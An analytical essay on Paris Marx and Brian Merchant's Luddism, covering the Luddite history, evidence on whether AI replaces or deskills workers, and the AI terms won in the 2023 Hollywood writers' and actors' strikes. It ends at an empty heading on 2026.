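# Paris Marx and Brian Merchant on AI, Labor and Luddism

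## What Paris Marx and Brian Merchant mean by Luddism

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast Tech Won't Save Us and writes the newsletter Disconnect. His books include *Road to Nowhere*, on Silicon Valley's ideas about transportation, and *Hyperscale*, which came out in October 2026. In *Hyperscale is out in two weeks!*, Marx (2026) presented it as the first book from a major publisher on the construction of AI data centers and the backlash against it.

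Brian Merchant is a journalist and former technology columnist for the Los Angeles Times. He wrote *The One Device* (2017), a history of the iPhone, and *Blood in the Machine* (2023), which New Books Network describes as a history of the Luddites that also explains the power of big tech today. By September 2023 he had appeared on Marx's podcast more often than any other guest. The Nation's *Paris Marx* (2023), which the magazine keeps updated, lists another appearance in April 2026.

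The Luddites were English cloth workers who began breaking selected machines in 1811, after petitions to Parliament had failed. Marx and Merchant take from them the principle that people may refuse a particular technology when somebody is using it to exploit them, and they call this principle Luddism. Merchant's shortest version, in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), is "questioning who machinery serves." On this view, judging a machine requires asking who owns it and on what terms other people must work with it, so the same machine may be acceptable in one workshop and not in another.

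Most people know "Luddite" as an insult for someone who can't cope with new things. Merchant traces the insult to the Luddites' enemies, since royal proclamations and prosecutors described the machine-breakers as deluded. Some people now choose to call themselves Luddites. *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) mentions a group of young New Yorkers who call themselves the Luddite Club.

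Luddism in this sense doesn't mean hating technology either. The cloth workers made their living with machines, and Merchant says many of them tinkered with their own equipment at home.

Luddism is harder to distinguish from an old hope on the left that machines will free everyone from drudgery once ownership changes. Marx and Merchant don't object to that outcome, but they reject accepting harm now in the hope of reaching it. Paris Marx used to hold the view they now reject.

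### The history as Merchant tells it

Merchant gives his fullest spoken account in *The Real History of the Luddites*, a September 2023 episode of Tech Won't Save Us. He begins with families who wove or knitted in their cottages, bought their own raw materials, and sold to merchants at customary "fair prices." Then entrepreneurs began to gather workers and machines under one roof, where a single owner took the profit. In *Blood in the Machine*, an episode of 99% Invisible, Merchant says the workers most hated having to "stand at their command."

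He says the older arrangement lasted about 200 years, which makes it sound more settled than it was. Griffin's review of the scholarship, *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, records that London stocking-makers smashed their masters' frames in the 1710s over the use of apprentices, and that Nottingham workers destroyed some 300 frames belonging to one employer in the 1770s. Cotton weaving at home owed its best years to a then-recent boom.

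Unions were illegal, so the workers petitioned Parliament for minimum wages and for enforcement of the old trade rules, such as the seven-year apprenticeship. Parliament instead repealed the rules for the woollen trades in 1809, a date Griffin confirms. Merchant treats this as the point at which the workers had no lawful options left.

The first protests, early in 1811, were gentle. Knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed a small part called the jack-wire from their employers' frames and left the wires in churches to bargain for better treatment. When that failed, a crowd broke about 60 frames there on 11 March. Later came letters signed by "General Ludd," which told an owner to take down the offending machines or face an attack. At Bulwell on 10 November, the attackers destroyed every wide frame in a hosier's house but left the standard frames alone, even though one of their men had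 been shot dead. Soon afterwards, Griffin adds, they began to break some standard frames too, where employers were paying reduced wages or using women to run them.

That last detail is the best evidence for Merchant's reading, because the same machine was being used on different terms. But it is also awkward for him, because the Luddites were partly defending a skilled man's trade against women and the unapprenticed. A woman hired to work a frame might have disagreed with them about whom it served.

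The raids won short-lived concessions. In March 1811 a public meeting in Nottingham resolved to restore piece rates, and later agreements followed, but some employers did not keep to them. Brian Merchant says many merchants sympathized with the workers and raised their pay until bigger, less scrupulous factories undercut them. His account thus raises a serious difficulty for refusal as a tactic, because an employer who gives up a machine can lose business to one who keeps it.

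The state sided with the factory owners. It sent thousands of troops, and in 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. The turning point in Yorkshire was the failed attack on Rawfolds Mill on 12 April 1812, in which two Luddites died. A group led by George Mellor, a young cloth finisher, then murdered the mill owner William Horsfall, and in January 1813 Mellor and others were hanged. Merchant attributes the movement's end to this repression and to the loss of public sympathy after the murder. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' own writings, attributes it to spies and soldiers but also to acquittals, pardons, cheaper food, the return of foreign trade and some concessions on wages.

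The episode needs a few corrections, none of which damages its argument. In the transcript, Mellor appears as "George Miller" and the workers' campaign starts a century too early. Marx introduces the Luddites as the first opponents of machines, but weavers in Spitalfields, London, were burning looms in 1675.

### "If! If! If!"

Merchant returns most often to a conversation between Mellor and his friend John Booth, a follower of the reformer Robert Owen. Booth says machinery could be a great blessing if society were "differently constituted," because it would spare people toil and everybody would share the benefit. Mellor answers, "If! If! If!" He says society is not differently constituted and asks why anyone should expect it to be soon.

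Mellor argues that even if Booth's better society would make good use of machines, that is no reason to put up with them in the present one, where owners take the gains and croppers like him, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, lose their trade. Booth could have replied that machines might help bring the better society about, in which case breaking them would delay it. Merchant doesn't dismiss that possibility. He says most people didn't think Owen's aims were bad, but thought a "latent hope" was no help to families who could not buy food. He sees Booth's argument repeated in promises that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match humans across the board, will one day fix the climate and reduce inequality.

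It is hard to say how much of the exchange is authentic. It comes from the local historian Frank Peel, who gathered the memories of participants and old inhabitants long after the events. The historian E. P. Thompson, introducing a reissue of Peel (1968), judged his general account of Yorkshire Luddism more accurate than those of several later scholars, but that is little evidence that the dialogue is accurate. It is safest to treat the scene as a good statement of a dispute people really had. According to Merchant, Mellor talked Booth into joining, and Booth was among the dead at Rawfolds.

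Marx has moved roughly from Booth's position to Mellor's. He began writing about technology in 2015, criticizing the $10,000 version of the Apple Watch and later the gig economy's dependence on desperate workers. In a later Disconnect essay, Marx recalled that for some years he still thought technology "could easily be seized in the future for the common good," and so should not be the main target. He no longer believes this and proudly calls himself a Luddite.

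In the 2023 episode, Marx draws on the historian David Noble for two claims. The first is that people should judge technology by what it does to them now. The second is that those with capital steer which technologies get developed. They choose inventions that strengthen managers over ones that would strengthen workers, even when the inventions they choose are less efficient and cost more.

Spinning complicates the first claim. Workers rioted against spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, and anyone judging by immediate effects would have sided with them. But the machines' cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, which gave many displaced spinners new work and produced the high wages that weavers later fought to keep. The immediate effects were a poor guide to what came next, though no worse than the optimism of economists who saw spinning turn out well and assumed that weaving would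 too.

As evidence for the second claim, Merchant describes a device that cloth workers developed to measure the thread count of cloth, and hence its quality. They proposed it as a basis for fairer pay, and the merchants turned it down. But by Merchant's account they did so because it would have cost them money, which doesn't show that they would pay extra for control. The power loom is a better test. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calculates that the first commercially usable model, patented in 1803, ran at an effective 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good weaver at home. It could compete partly because a companion machine saved preparation time, and partly because mill owners could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women at lower pay. So a slower machine did come into use through the control that a factory gave its owner, but it also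 covered its costs, if only barely. Because control here was a way of making money, Noble's stronger claim, that managers will sacrifice money to get control, needs other evidence.

### The doorbell on trial

At the end of the episode, Merchant announced a "Luddite tribunal" at a New York bar on 12 October 2023, with a panel made up of himself, Marx, the writer Edward Ongweso Jr., the artist Molly Crabapple and the labor reporter Alex Press. Audience members would bring gadgets, and the panel would judge whether each one served society or whether the exploitation and harm it caused outweighed the case for its existence. The panel would smash the gadgets it found guilty with a sledgehammer. Merchant's example was a Ring doorbell, which films whoever comes to the door.

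Applying the definition to the doorbell gives a partial answer. The camera serves the householder, who can see the porch, and the company that sells it. It also films people who come to the door, including delivery drivers, who have no say in the matter, and Merchant counts the surveillance of drivers among the abuses. Asking whom the machine serves helps identify these competing interests, but it does not settle how much a householder's convenience should weigh against a driver's exposure, and the tribunal had no rule for that either. A verdict on doorbells in general is also less selective than the Luddites' practice soon after Bulwell, when they targeted standard frames that employers were running at reduced wages or with women. A doorbell whose footage never left the house might deserve a different verdict.

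The event was meant as fun, and the format has caught on. 404 Media reported in 2026 on New York's "Summer of Ludd," where a crowd found a giant cardboard "GPT phone" guilty and stamped on it. The executioner's hammer carried the Luddites' slogan about Enoch Taylor, a blacksmith whose firm made both the machines the Luddites broke and the hammers they used.

### How much of the damage did machines do?

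To show what was at stake, Marx cites Merchant's figures for weavers' weekly earnings, which fell 44 percent, from 25 shillings in 1800 to 14 in 1811. The size of the fall is believable. Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* puts the top of the range at 23 shillings around 1800, and Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) uses a series that drops from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820. The timing is in some dispute, since Allen's estimates for a good full-time weaver have the golden age lasting until about 1814.

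It is much harder to blame machines for the fall before 1811. Acemoglu and Johnson report about 2,400 power looms in the whole country in 1813, and 212,000 handloom weavers. In Allen's figures, a home weaver works about 47 hours a week, and the power looms of the time were no faster than a good weaver but ran for longer. Roughly, then, 2,400 looms running six days a week could have done the work of perhaps 2,000 to 4,200 people, or 1 to 2 percent of the trade.

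Binfield writes that machines were not "the only, or even the major, threat" to these workers. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and the government's Orders in Council, which barred trade with France and its allies, shut weavers out of foreign markets. This mattered a great deal because the industry supplied over 40 percent of British exports by the mid-1810s. Bad harvests pushed up the price of food. Handloom weaving was also easy to learn and had become crowded, growing from 108,000 weavers in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806.

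Merchant concedes on 99% Invisible that few power looms were running when the anger began, and speaks of the "long shadow" they cast. A machine can lower pay merely by being available, which is also his main point about AI. But power looms were barely profitable in 1811, so they were not yet much of a threat. They did the most damage to cotton weavers later, in the 1820s.

The case is stronger in other trades. *Some Notes on the Luddites* (Hozumi, 1956) reports that one shearing frame did the work of four croppers in Yorkshire, so Mellor had good reason to fear it. In Nottingham, however, the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found no new machinery. Hosiers used wide frames left over from fashions that no longer sold to make cheap stockings, which were cut from a sheet of fabric and sewn up. Hozumi still counts this as a grievance against machines, since the new use saved labor. But according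 to Griffin's survey, the most common motive in the early Midlands attacks was to force concessions from an employer by wrecking his property, regardless of what the machine did. That fits Marx and Merchant's view of Luddism as a labor dispute better than it fits their definition, in which people refuse a technology because of what it does. Marx's chosen example, weavers' wages, also comes from the trade in which machines explain the least.

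Binfield would go further and restrict the word to its own period, because using it more widely ignores how particular the conditions were then. This is a fair warning about evidence, but it doesn't affect the principle, which Marx and Merchant could defend without citing the Luddites.

### Who gained, and when

Industrialization eventually made nearly everyone in Britain richer, which counts against the Luddites. The radical journalist William Cobbett made the basic argument to them in 1816, when he wrote that money saved on wages in one trade gets spent in another and creates work there. A district that refuses machines can also lose its industry, as Essex and East Anglia largely lost their cloth trade to Yorkshire, which had the machines.

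Acemoglu and Johnson accept the long-run gain but dispute who received it. The real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Few weavers could move to better work, because cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs over those years, at around 10 shillings a week. Real wages across the economy were roughly flat until sometime in the 1830s, and prosperity did not spread widely until after about 1850, when a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor, but retracted that view in print two years later. The Stone Center at MIT (2026) attributes his change of mind to the collapse of the weavers' living standards.

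Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains from automation when it comes with new kinds of work, or enough hiring elsewhere, and when they have the power to bargain for their part. British weavers before 1820 had little new work or hiring to turn to, and the law barred them from bargaining. Cobbett could therefore be right about the long run without the weavers' complaint being mistaken. Before they started breaking machines, the cloth workers had asked for a minimum wage, enforcement of existing law and, as Merchant tells it, a more gradual introduction of the machines. The later rise in living standards is a good argument against banning the power loom but a much weaker one against those requests.

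## Does AI replace workers or weaken their bargaining position?

Weavers' earnings were falling before power looms could do much of their work, so workers can get poorer before machines replace them. Marx and Merchant think something similar is happening with AI. To test that, it helps to separate three claims that people often confuse.

Replacement means that an AI system does the whole job, so the employer no longer needs a person for it. Deskilling means that the system does enough of the job to leave only simpler, lower-paid work. The remaining claim is that an employer can use AI as a threat, which may get workers to accept lower pay or drop a demand even when the system couldn't do the job.

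If AI replaces workers, there should be fewer jobs, and if it deskills a trade, the people who still work in it should earn less. The effect of merely threatening workers with replacement is much harder to detect, because nobody records when a worker decides not to ask for a raise.

Marx doubts that AI will replace workers on a large scale, but he is sure employers are using it to deskill them. He also thinks employers use talk of AI against workers, a threat Merchant describes more plainly. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast from July, Merchant said managers can invoke AI to speed up work or to discourage people from organizing or asking for raises. He summed up their message as "we have the AI waiting at the gate."

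### Marx's argument from the last automation scare

Marx makes his case in *Sacrifice your job for the glorious AI future*, an essay in Disconnect. He discusses a podcast interview from "last month" that Fortune (2026) reported in March, so the essay dates from April 2026. In the interview, Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, said that most people don't enjoy their jobs and that those who lost them could use AI tools to start a "mini business." This reminded Marx of Uber telling drivers that it was making them their own bosses.

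His argument starts with predictions in the headlines a little over a decade ago that AI and robots would wipe out close to half of all jobs. Self-driving cars were supposed to replace truckers and taxi drivers, and robots were supposed to cook burgers and look after old people. None of this happened on anything like the promised scale, and Japan was already moving away from care robots while people in North America and Europe were still expecting them.

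The figure behind those headlines came from a 2013 paper by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who judged 47 percent of American jobs to be at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, the sociologist Aaron Benanav (2023) says they claimed the jobs "would disappear," which overstates their estimate. But he makes a good criticism of their method. Frey and Osborne had experts judge which tasks computers could take over, then used a database of job requirements to identify vulnerable jobs. Real jobs vary far more than the database shows, and lathe operators in different plants may do quite different tasks. When OECD researchers reran the numbers in 2016 with more realistic descriptions of jobs, the American figure dropped below 10 percent.

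Benanav adds that few occupations disappeared outright in the twentieth century. Longshoremen, for example, stopped carrying cargo by hand and learned to operate cranes. He expected much the same of ChatGPT, and predicted that a new estimate by OpenAI researchers that language models threatened 49 percent of jobs would shrink to 10 percent or less. Marx interviewed him for the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Chatbots Won't Take Many Jobs*, where the worry was that AI would "further empower employers."

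Marx says the technology of the 2010s weakened workers' bargaining position. Uber and Amazon still needed large numbers of people. Uber put drivers on contracts, so that they had few of an employee's rights and little control over their pay, and used an algorithm to hand out the work. Amazon kept unions out of its warehouses, paid less than other logistics firms and used algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors and paces work, to enforce very aggressive targets. Its injury rates were well above the industry average.

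Marx also says that workers accepted these terms because they were desperate after the financial crisis. He gives this point too little weight. If desperation was much of the reason, the same software might have done less harm in a tight labor market, and a government that kept unemployment low would be helping drivers and packers even if it never regulated the software.

He also argues that executives gain from exaggeration. Talk of mass unemployment in the 2010s got people debating a basic income, on the theory that the state would soon have to support everybody, while companies changed the terms of work with little resistance. Executives are making large forecasts again. Fortune reports that the head of the software company ServiceNow expects unemployment above 30 percent within years. Executives' interest in exaggerating is a good reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't make them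 false.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that many companies engage in "AI washing," blaming AI for layoffs they had other reasons to make. Merchant cites the remark to support his own view, and it is fairly strong evidence because Altman could have let those companies' claims stand. Oxford Economics similarly concluded, according to a summary by index.vn, that firms have not replaced labor with AI on a large scale and often use it to justify cuts.

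Marx thinks generative AI is repeating the pattern. He accepts that some people are losing work to it, but says that often a company lays off writers or artists, generates the text or pictures, and then brings in a professional to fix them "at a lower rate." He considers executives' wish to "deskill and disempower workers" a far more important driver than any new technology. He therefore proposes stronger rights at work, laws against these practices, and a revival of unions.

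This is plausible as a complaint about where attention went in the 2010s. It is weaker as a reason to prefer labor law to a basic income, since the two are compatible. A basic income also gives workers bargaining power, because they can turn down a bad rate.

Nuno Teles accepts most of this diagnosis in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026). He expects employers to use AI to deskill work and hold down pay, but he tells the left to resist the "temptations of Luddism," because AI under worker power and public control could get rid of drudgery. John Booth had a similar hope for machinery, though Teles wants workers to start fighting over the terms now.

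### What correcting AI output does to pay

Merchant's evidence comes largely from "AI Killed My Job," a series in his newsletter *Blood in the Machine* for which he asks workers to send in their stories. By September 2025, when he appeared on Marx's *Will AI Kill Your Job?*, he had published entries on tech workers and translators. By July 2026 he had talked to hundreds of people. He admits the sample is "a little bit self selecting," so it can show how AI changes a job but not how often this happens.

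Some of the stories describe outright replacement. Merchant explains that many illustrators can't live on magazine and book covers alone, so they also draw for advertising agencies and for companies' internal presentations. Companies now generate much of that internal art with AI, because art 60 or 70 percent as good is enough when no outsider will see it. Translators more often describe deskilling. They now check AI translations, and their managers argue that checking takes less skill and should cost less.

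Neither Merchant nor Marx gives actual rates, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, earning $36 an hour. An agency then offers her 5 cents a word to correct AI output. She can correct 500 words an hour, so she would earn $25 an hour.

| | Translating | Correcting AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per word | 12 cents | 5 cents |
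| Words per hour | 300 | 500 |
| Pay per hour | $36 | $25 |
| Hours for a 90,000-word book | 300 | 180 |
| Pay for the book | $10,800 | $4,500 |

Her hourly pay has dropped by about 31 percent even though her hourly output has gone up by two-thirds. To get back to $36, she would have to correct 720 words an hour, and at that speed she would probably start missing errors.

The same software could have made her better off. Any rate above 7.2 cents a word would raise her hourly pay. At 9 cents, she would earn $45 an hour and the agency would still save a quarter of its costs. The rate depends on who else will take the work and whether she can afford to refuse it, and so far the example supports Marx.

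Even if a union won the 9-cent rate, the agency might still need fewer translators, because the book now takes 180 hours instead of 300. Unless cheaper translation brings in more orders, that is 40 percent less work. The agency in this example both transforms work and eliminates it, whereas Marx writes as if companies mostly transform it.

Demand for translation may grow. Merchant gives the example of a traveler in Japan who points a phone at a menu, and he accepts that this is a new market because hardly anyone hired an interpreter to order ramen. But it doesn't create much work for translators. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) cites research in which generative AI displaced online freelancers and lowered their incomes, which is consistent with the interviews in Merchant's series.

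### What the payroll records show

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who have updated it several times. The August 2026 version uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect, and compares employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

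They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three it rose by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap.

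A figure of 16 percent from an earlier version still circulates and is easy to misread. It is the decline in employment that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated for young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to workers of the same age in the least exposed ones, after adjusting for changes at each firm. Actual employment of these young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025. The economists no longer lead with the adjusted estimate. They explain in a plain-language summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that such estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data.

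Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether AI caused the gap. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their work, employment is flat or rising. On the other hand, the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Adjusting for education weakens the result most. The difference for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education could be a rival explanation, or AI could be affecting graduates' occupations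 more because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

The evidence is mixed for Marx. The absence of mass displacement fits his skepticism. The gap for young workers in exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring, since they have not been leaving or losing those jobs at a higher rate. The records would look roughly like this if companies were using AI as a pretext for layoffs they would have made anyway.

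The evidence on pay fits his argument less well. Deskilling and the threat of replacement should both push pay down, but the economists found that firms were adjusting through employment rather than base pay. Marx and Merchant could reasonably reply that the sample contains only full-time employees. An employer seldom cuts the salary of someone already on staff, whereas a freelance translator may have to agree on a new rate for every job. So the study doesn't refute what Merchant's translators told him, but it suggests that their experience hasn't yet spread to ordinary salaried work.

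The hiring result also suggests a limit to Marx's remedy. A union contract can stop an employer from cutting a clerk's pay, but it does much less for a graduate the employer never hires.

### Whether the old failed forecast still counts

In Disconnect, Marx asks whether anyone really believes AI is as powerful as executives say, answers "I certainly don't," and infers that it is unlikely to have the effect on work they describe. His argument depends on this judgment of the technology and fails if the judgment is wrong.

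AI systems have become much better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they solved 4.4 percent of the problems on a widely used software engineering test in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite a 2025 comparison in which AI matched or outperformed industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Both results are from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current systems can do. When the output is as good as a professional's, the client doesn't need to pay someone to correct it, so the correction work that Marx describes may be a stage on the way to replacement.

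The forecasts of the 2010s failed for two reasons. First, self-driving cars and burger robots couldn't do the work well enough, but that is weak evidence about systems that can match professionals on many of the tasks they are compared on. Second, Frey and Osborne treated a job as a list of tasks, which is still a mistake. Even if a system scored perfectly on every task, it would be unclear who would find the clients, work out what they want and take the blame when something goes wrong.

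In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even though he expects jobs to change radically and takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. His argument doesn't assume that AI is weak, so it supports Marx's conclusion better than Marx's own doubts about the technology do. It may not hold for long, though. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two debaters, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, while Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

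OpenAI's 49 percent figure, which Benanav dismissed, has so far been a poor guide to how many jobs would vanish, as nothing like half of all jobs have gone. But the Stanford economists sort occupations using exposure ratings from the same OpenAI research, and young workers have fallen behind in the jobs rated as more exposed. The ratings therefore seem to have been a useful guide to where hiring would weaken, provided education doesn't turn out to explain the pattern.

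In *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026), an extract from his book *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that employers have always wanted both to control workers and to replace them. He begins with Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, who wanted employers to watch their workers closely and divide their labor into standard, measurable tasks. Babbage saw this as a step toward automating the work altogether. On this account, control helps employers replace workers, because it is easier to build a machine for each task once the job has been divided.

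Lovely, like Marx, uses Amazon as an example. A packer there told The Guardian that the monitoring makes you feel "like you're in prison," and Lovely says the same company is leading the effort to replace workers entirely. He also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which more than 40 percent of over a thousand large employers planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. Employers may not carry out these plans, but they would mostly be buying the technology, so Marx's point about executives who exaggerate what they sell isn't enough to dismiss the plans. The article has one error, in a photo caption stating that employment of young workers in the most exposed fields fell 16 percent "in just over a year." The Stanford economists' figure is a relative decline, not an absolute one, and covers nearly three years.

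If Lovely is right, that weakens Merchant's argument less than Marx's. Merchant told Bateman that for 200 years the question about automation has been what management can do with a machine, more than how powerful the machine is. In September he wrote in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that the jobs crisis had arrived, "kind of," and that so far AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them. He can say this without assuming that the technology will stay weak. But an employer's threat to replace workers becomes more credible as the technology improves. A translator who knows the software makes bad mistakes can challenge an agency's threat to replace her, but she has much less bargaining power once it stops making them.

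## The 2023 Hollywood strikes and artists' objections to generative AI

Unlike the translators Merchant wrote about, who had to negotiate alone, Hollywood's writers and actors have unions that bargain with all the major studios at once, and in 2023 they used those unions to set terms for AI. Marx backed both strikes but thought AI was only the newest part of the problem. In *How Hollywood used the digital transition against workers*, which Disconnect published on May 19, 2023, he argued that studios had spent decades using new technology to take control from the people who make and show films.

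### Who paid for the digital switch

Marx begins his account of the technology in the 1970s, when studios turned to fewer, bigger films and audiences moved to multiplexes. Relying on an n+1 article by Will Tavlin, he describes how a multiplex could tape a film's reels together and run them through automated platters onto several screens. Multiplexes then needed fewer unionized projectionists, and focus and sound got worse. At the largest multiplexes, the remaining projectionists sometimes had to watch more than twenty screens at once.

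In 2002 the major studios began working together to set a standard for digital projection. Cinemas had to buy projectors at $50,000 to $100,000 per screen, or $500,000 to $1 million for a ten-screen cinema. Upkeep cost up to $10,000 a year per projector, compared with $1,000 to $2,000 for a film projector. Over the ten years or so that a digital projector lasts, upkeep could total $100,000 per screen instead of $10,000 to $20,000.

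These figures suggest that cinemas got a poor deal. They give little support to Noble's claim that managers will give up money to gain control, because most of the money came from the cinemas. The studios helped many cinemas convert by paying a fee for each film booked, but they could cover it with what they saved by no longer making and shipping film prints. Marx thinks the switch also gave studios leverage over cinemas, and points to Disney's later demands for a larger cut of ticket sales and four weeks on a cinema's biggest screen. But Disney had bought Marvel and Lucasfilm by then, and few cinemas could have turned down its films in any format.

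Production is a better test because the studios were spending their own money. Digital editing let George Lucas copy performers from one shot of *The Phantom Menace* into another and open the eyes of actors who had blinked. But budgets for big films still rose as directors shot more footage, wanted more effects and had to pay to store it all. Tavlin concludes that executives accept the expense because they can reshape a film after the shoot. They may also accept it because spectacle sells tickets and a late change can rescue a film that isn't working. To show that studios gave up profit for control, Marx would need to estimate what the same films would have earned if made more cheaply, which he doesn't do.

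Marvel divides the visual effects for a film among many companies, more than twenty for *The Avengers*, so that none has much leverage, and a company that objects can lose future work. Streaming then gave studios their own route to audiences and let them keep viewing figures private, which made it harder for writers and actors to know how much a hit was worth. Marx expected AI to weaken workers' position further, with executives generating scripts and altering actors' performances after filming.

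He calls all this "a deliberate project," which overstates how coordinated it was. Cinema owners automated projection, Lucas wanted control for himself as a director, and Netflix came from outside the studio system. The pattern is still real, and it helps explain why the strikers wanted contract terms and not just promises. Keanu Reeves has a clause that stops studios from digitally altering his performances without his approval, but most actors can't get one by themselves.

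### The strikes and the writers' terms

About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on May 2, 2023. In July some 160,000 actors and other performers in SAG-AFTRA joined them, the first time in 63 years that the two groups had struck together. Pay from streaming was a central issue for both. A SAG-AFTRA negotiator said 87 percent of the union's members earned under $26,000 a year, according to The Markup's *The Writers’ Strike Over AI Is Bigger Than Hollywood* (2023).

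The most notorious AI proposal concerned background actors. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan these actors, pay them for one day, and use the scans forever without consent or further pay. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, denied proposing to use scans without consent or compensation. Marx's July article in Disconnect gave only the union's version. The written proposal would show which account is right.

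John Lopez, a screenwriter on the WGA's AI working group, described writers' fears about AI to Marx in Disconnect's *The act of writing is not typing* (2023). He expected studios to use AI to generate a bad script, hire a writer to fix it, and pay the lower fee for a rewrite, even though fixing a bad script can take more work than writing a new one. Marx has since described the same practice in other trades.

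The studios at first refused to negotiate over AI, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. By the time the strike ended on September 27, they had agreed to a new Article 72, included in the memorandum of agreement published by the WGA (2023). Its main rule is that a studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI screenplay to rewrite must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material. The AI draft doesn't reduce the writer's credit. A second writer later hired to revise her version gets the ordinary rewrite rate.

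Under a rule like this, the hypothetical translator would earn 12 cents a word for correcting AI output instead of 5. She would keep the benefit of working faster, and the agency would have no reason to prefer a bad machine draft just to pay her less.

A company also can't require a writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT. Writers may use one if the company consents, and they still receive their full pay. The company must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

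Supporters have sometimes described these terms as stronger than they are. Robert Ovetz, in Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work* (2023), wrote that companies can't force a screenwriter to use AI-produced material, but the clause on pay covers cases where a company gives a writer such material and instructs her to work from it. Lopez told Marx that AI can't originate a project, but in one of the contract's own examples, a studio supplies an AI-generated story. Article 72 doesn't expressly stop a studio from filming an AI-generated script without any writer. Copyright may be the bigger obstacle, since the US Copyright Office has refused to protect AI-generated work and a studio is unlikely to spend $100 million on a film that anyone could copy.

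The two sides left the issue of AI training unresolved. Lopez called the result an agreement "to agree to disagree." The WGA kept the right to argue that using writers' scripts to train AI requires their permission, and the studios kept the right to argue the opposite.

### Was it a Luddite tactic?

Merchant calls a flat contractual "no" a Luddite tactic, and it fits his definition. The writers refused particular uses of AI, not AI as such, and they did so by striking instead of smashing machines.

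The only outright prohibition in Article 72, though, is the ban on making writers use AI to write. The pay rule instead sets a price. It resembles the minimum wage that cloth workers asked Parliament for before they broke any machines, except that the writers could legally strike for it. It also eases a problem the Luddites never solved, which was competition from employers who kept using the machines. The major studios signed together, so none of them can use AI to undercut the others on writers' pay, but a producer outside the agreement still can.

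Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* made the best-known objection to the writers' AI demands at the time. The WGA initially demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI-generated text not serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. Techdirt supported the strike but likened these demands to banning planes because people enjoyed road trips. It argued that ChatGPT could do weeks of outlining in three minutes, so a union that kept writers from using it was making them obsolete. It added that writers should lose their jobs if AI could do them better.

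The settlement lets writers use AI with permission, which addresses the complaint about access to the tool but not the point about obsolescence. Lopez, who found the output poor in 2023, defended the pay rule as a way to remove the profit motive for using "suboptimal AI methods." As the output improves, the same rule will also make studios pay full price for scripts that need very little fixing. Viewers might have preferred cheaper films, or more of them. A union can reasonably reply that its members deserve a share of the savings, especially if the system learned from their scripts, but that argument is about fairness rather than quality.

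A minimum fee also does not guarantee that anyone gets hired. The WGA secured screenwriters' pay when studios employ them, along with minimum staffing for writers' rooms. This is much less than one striking writer claimed in telling Against the Current (2023) that the WGA had ensured AI would not replace screenwriters.

### What changed in 2026

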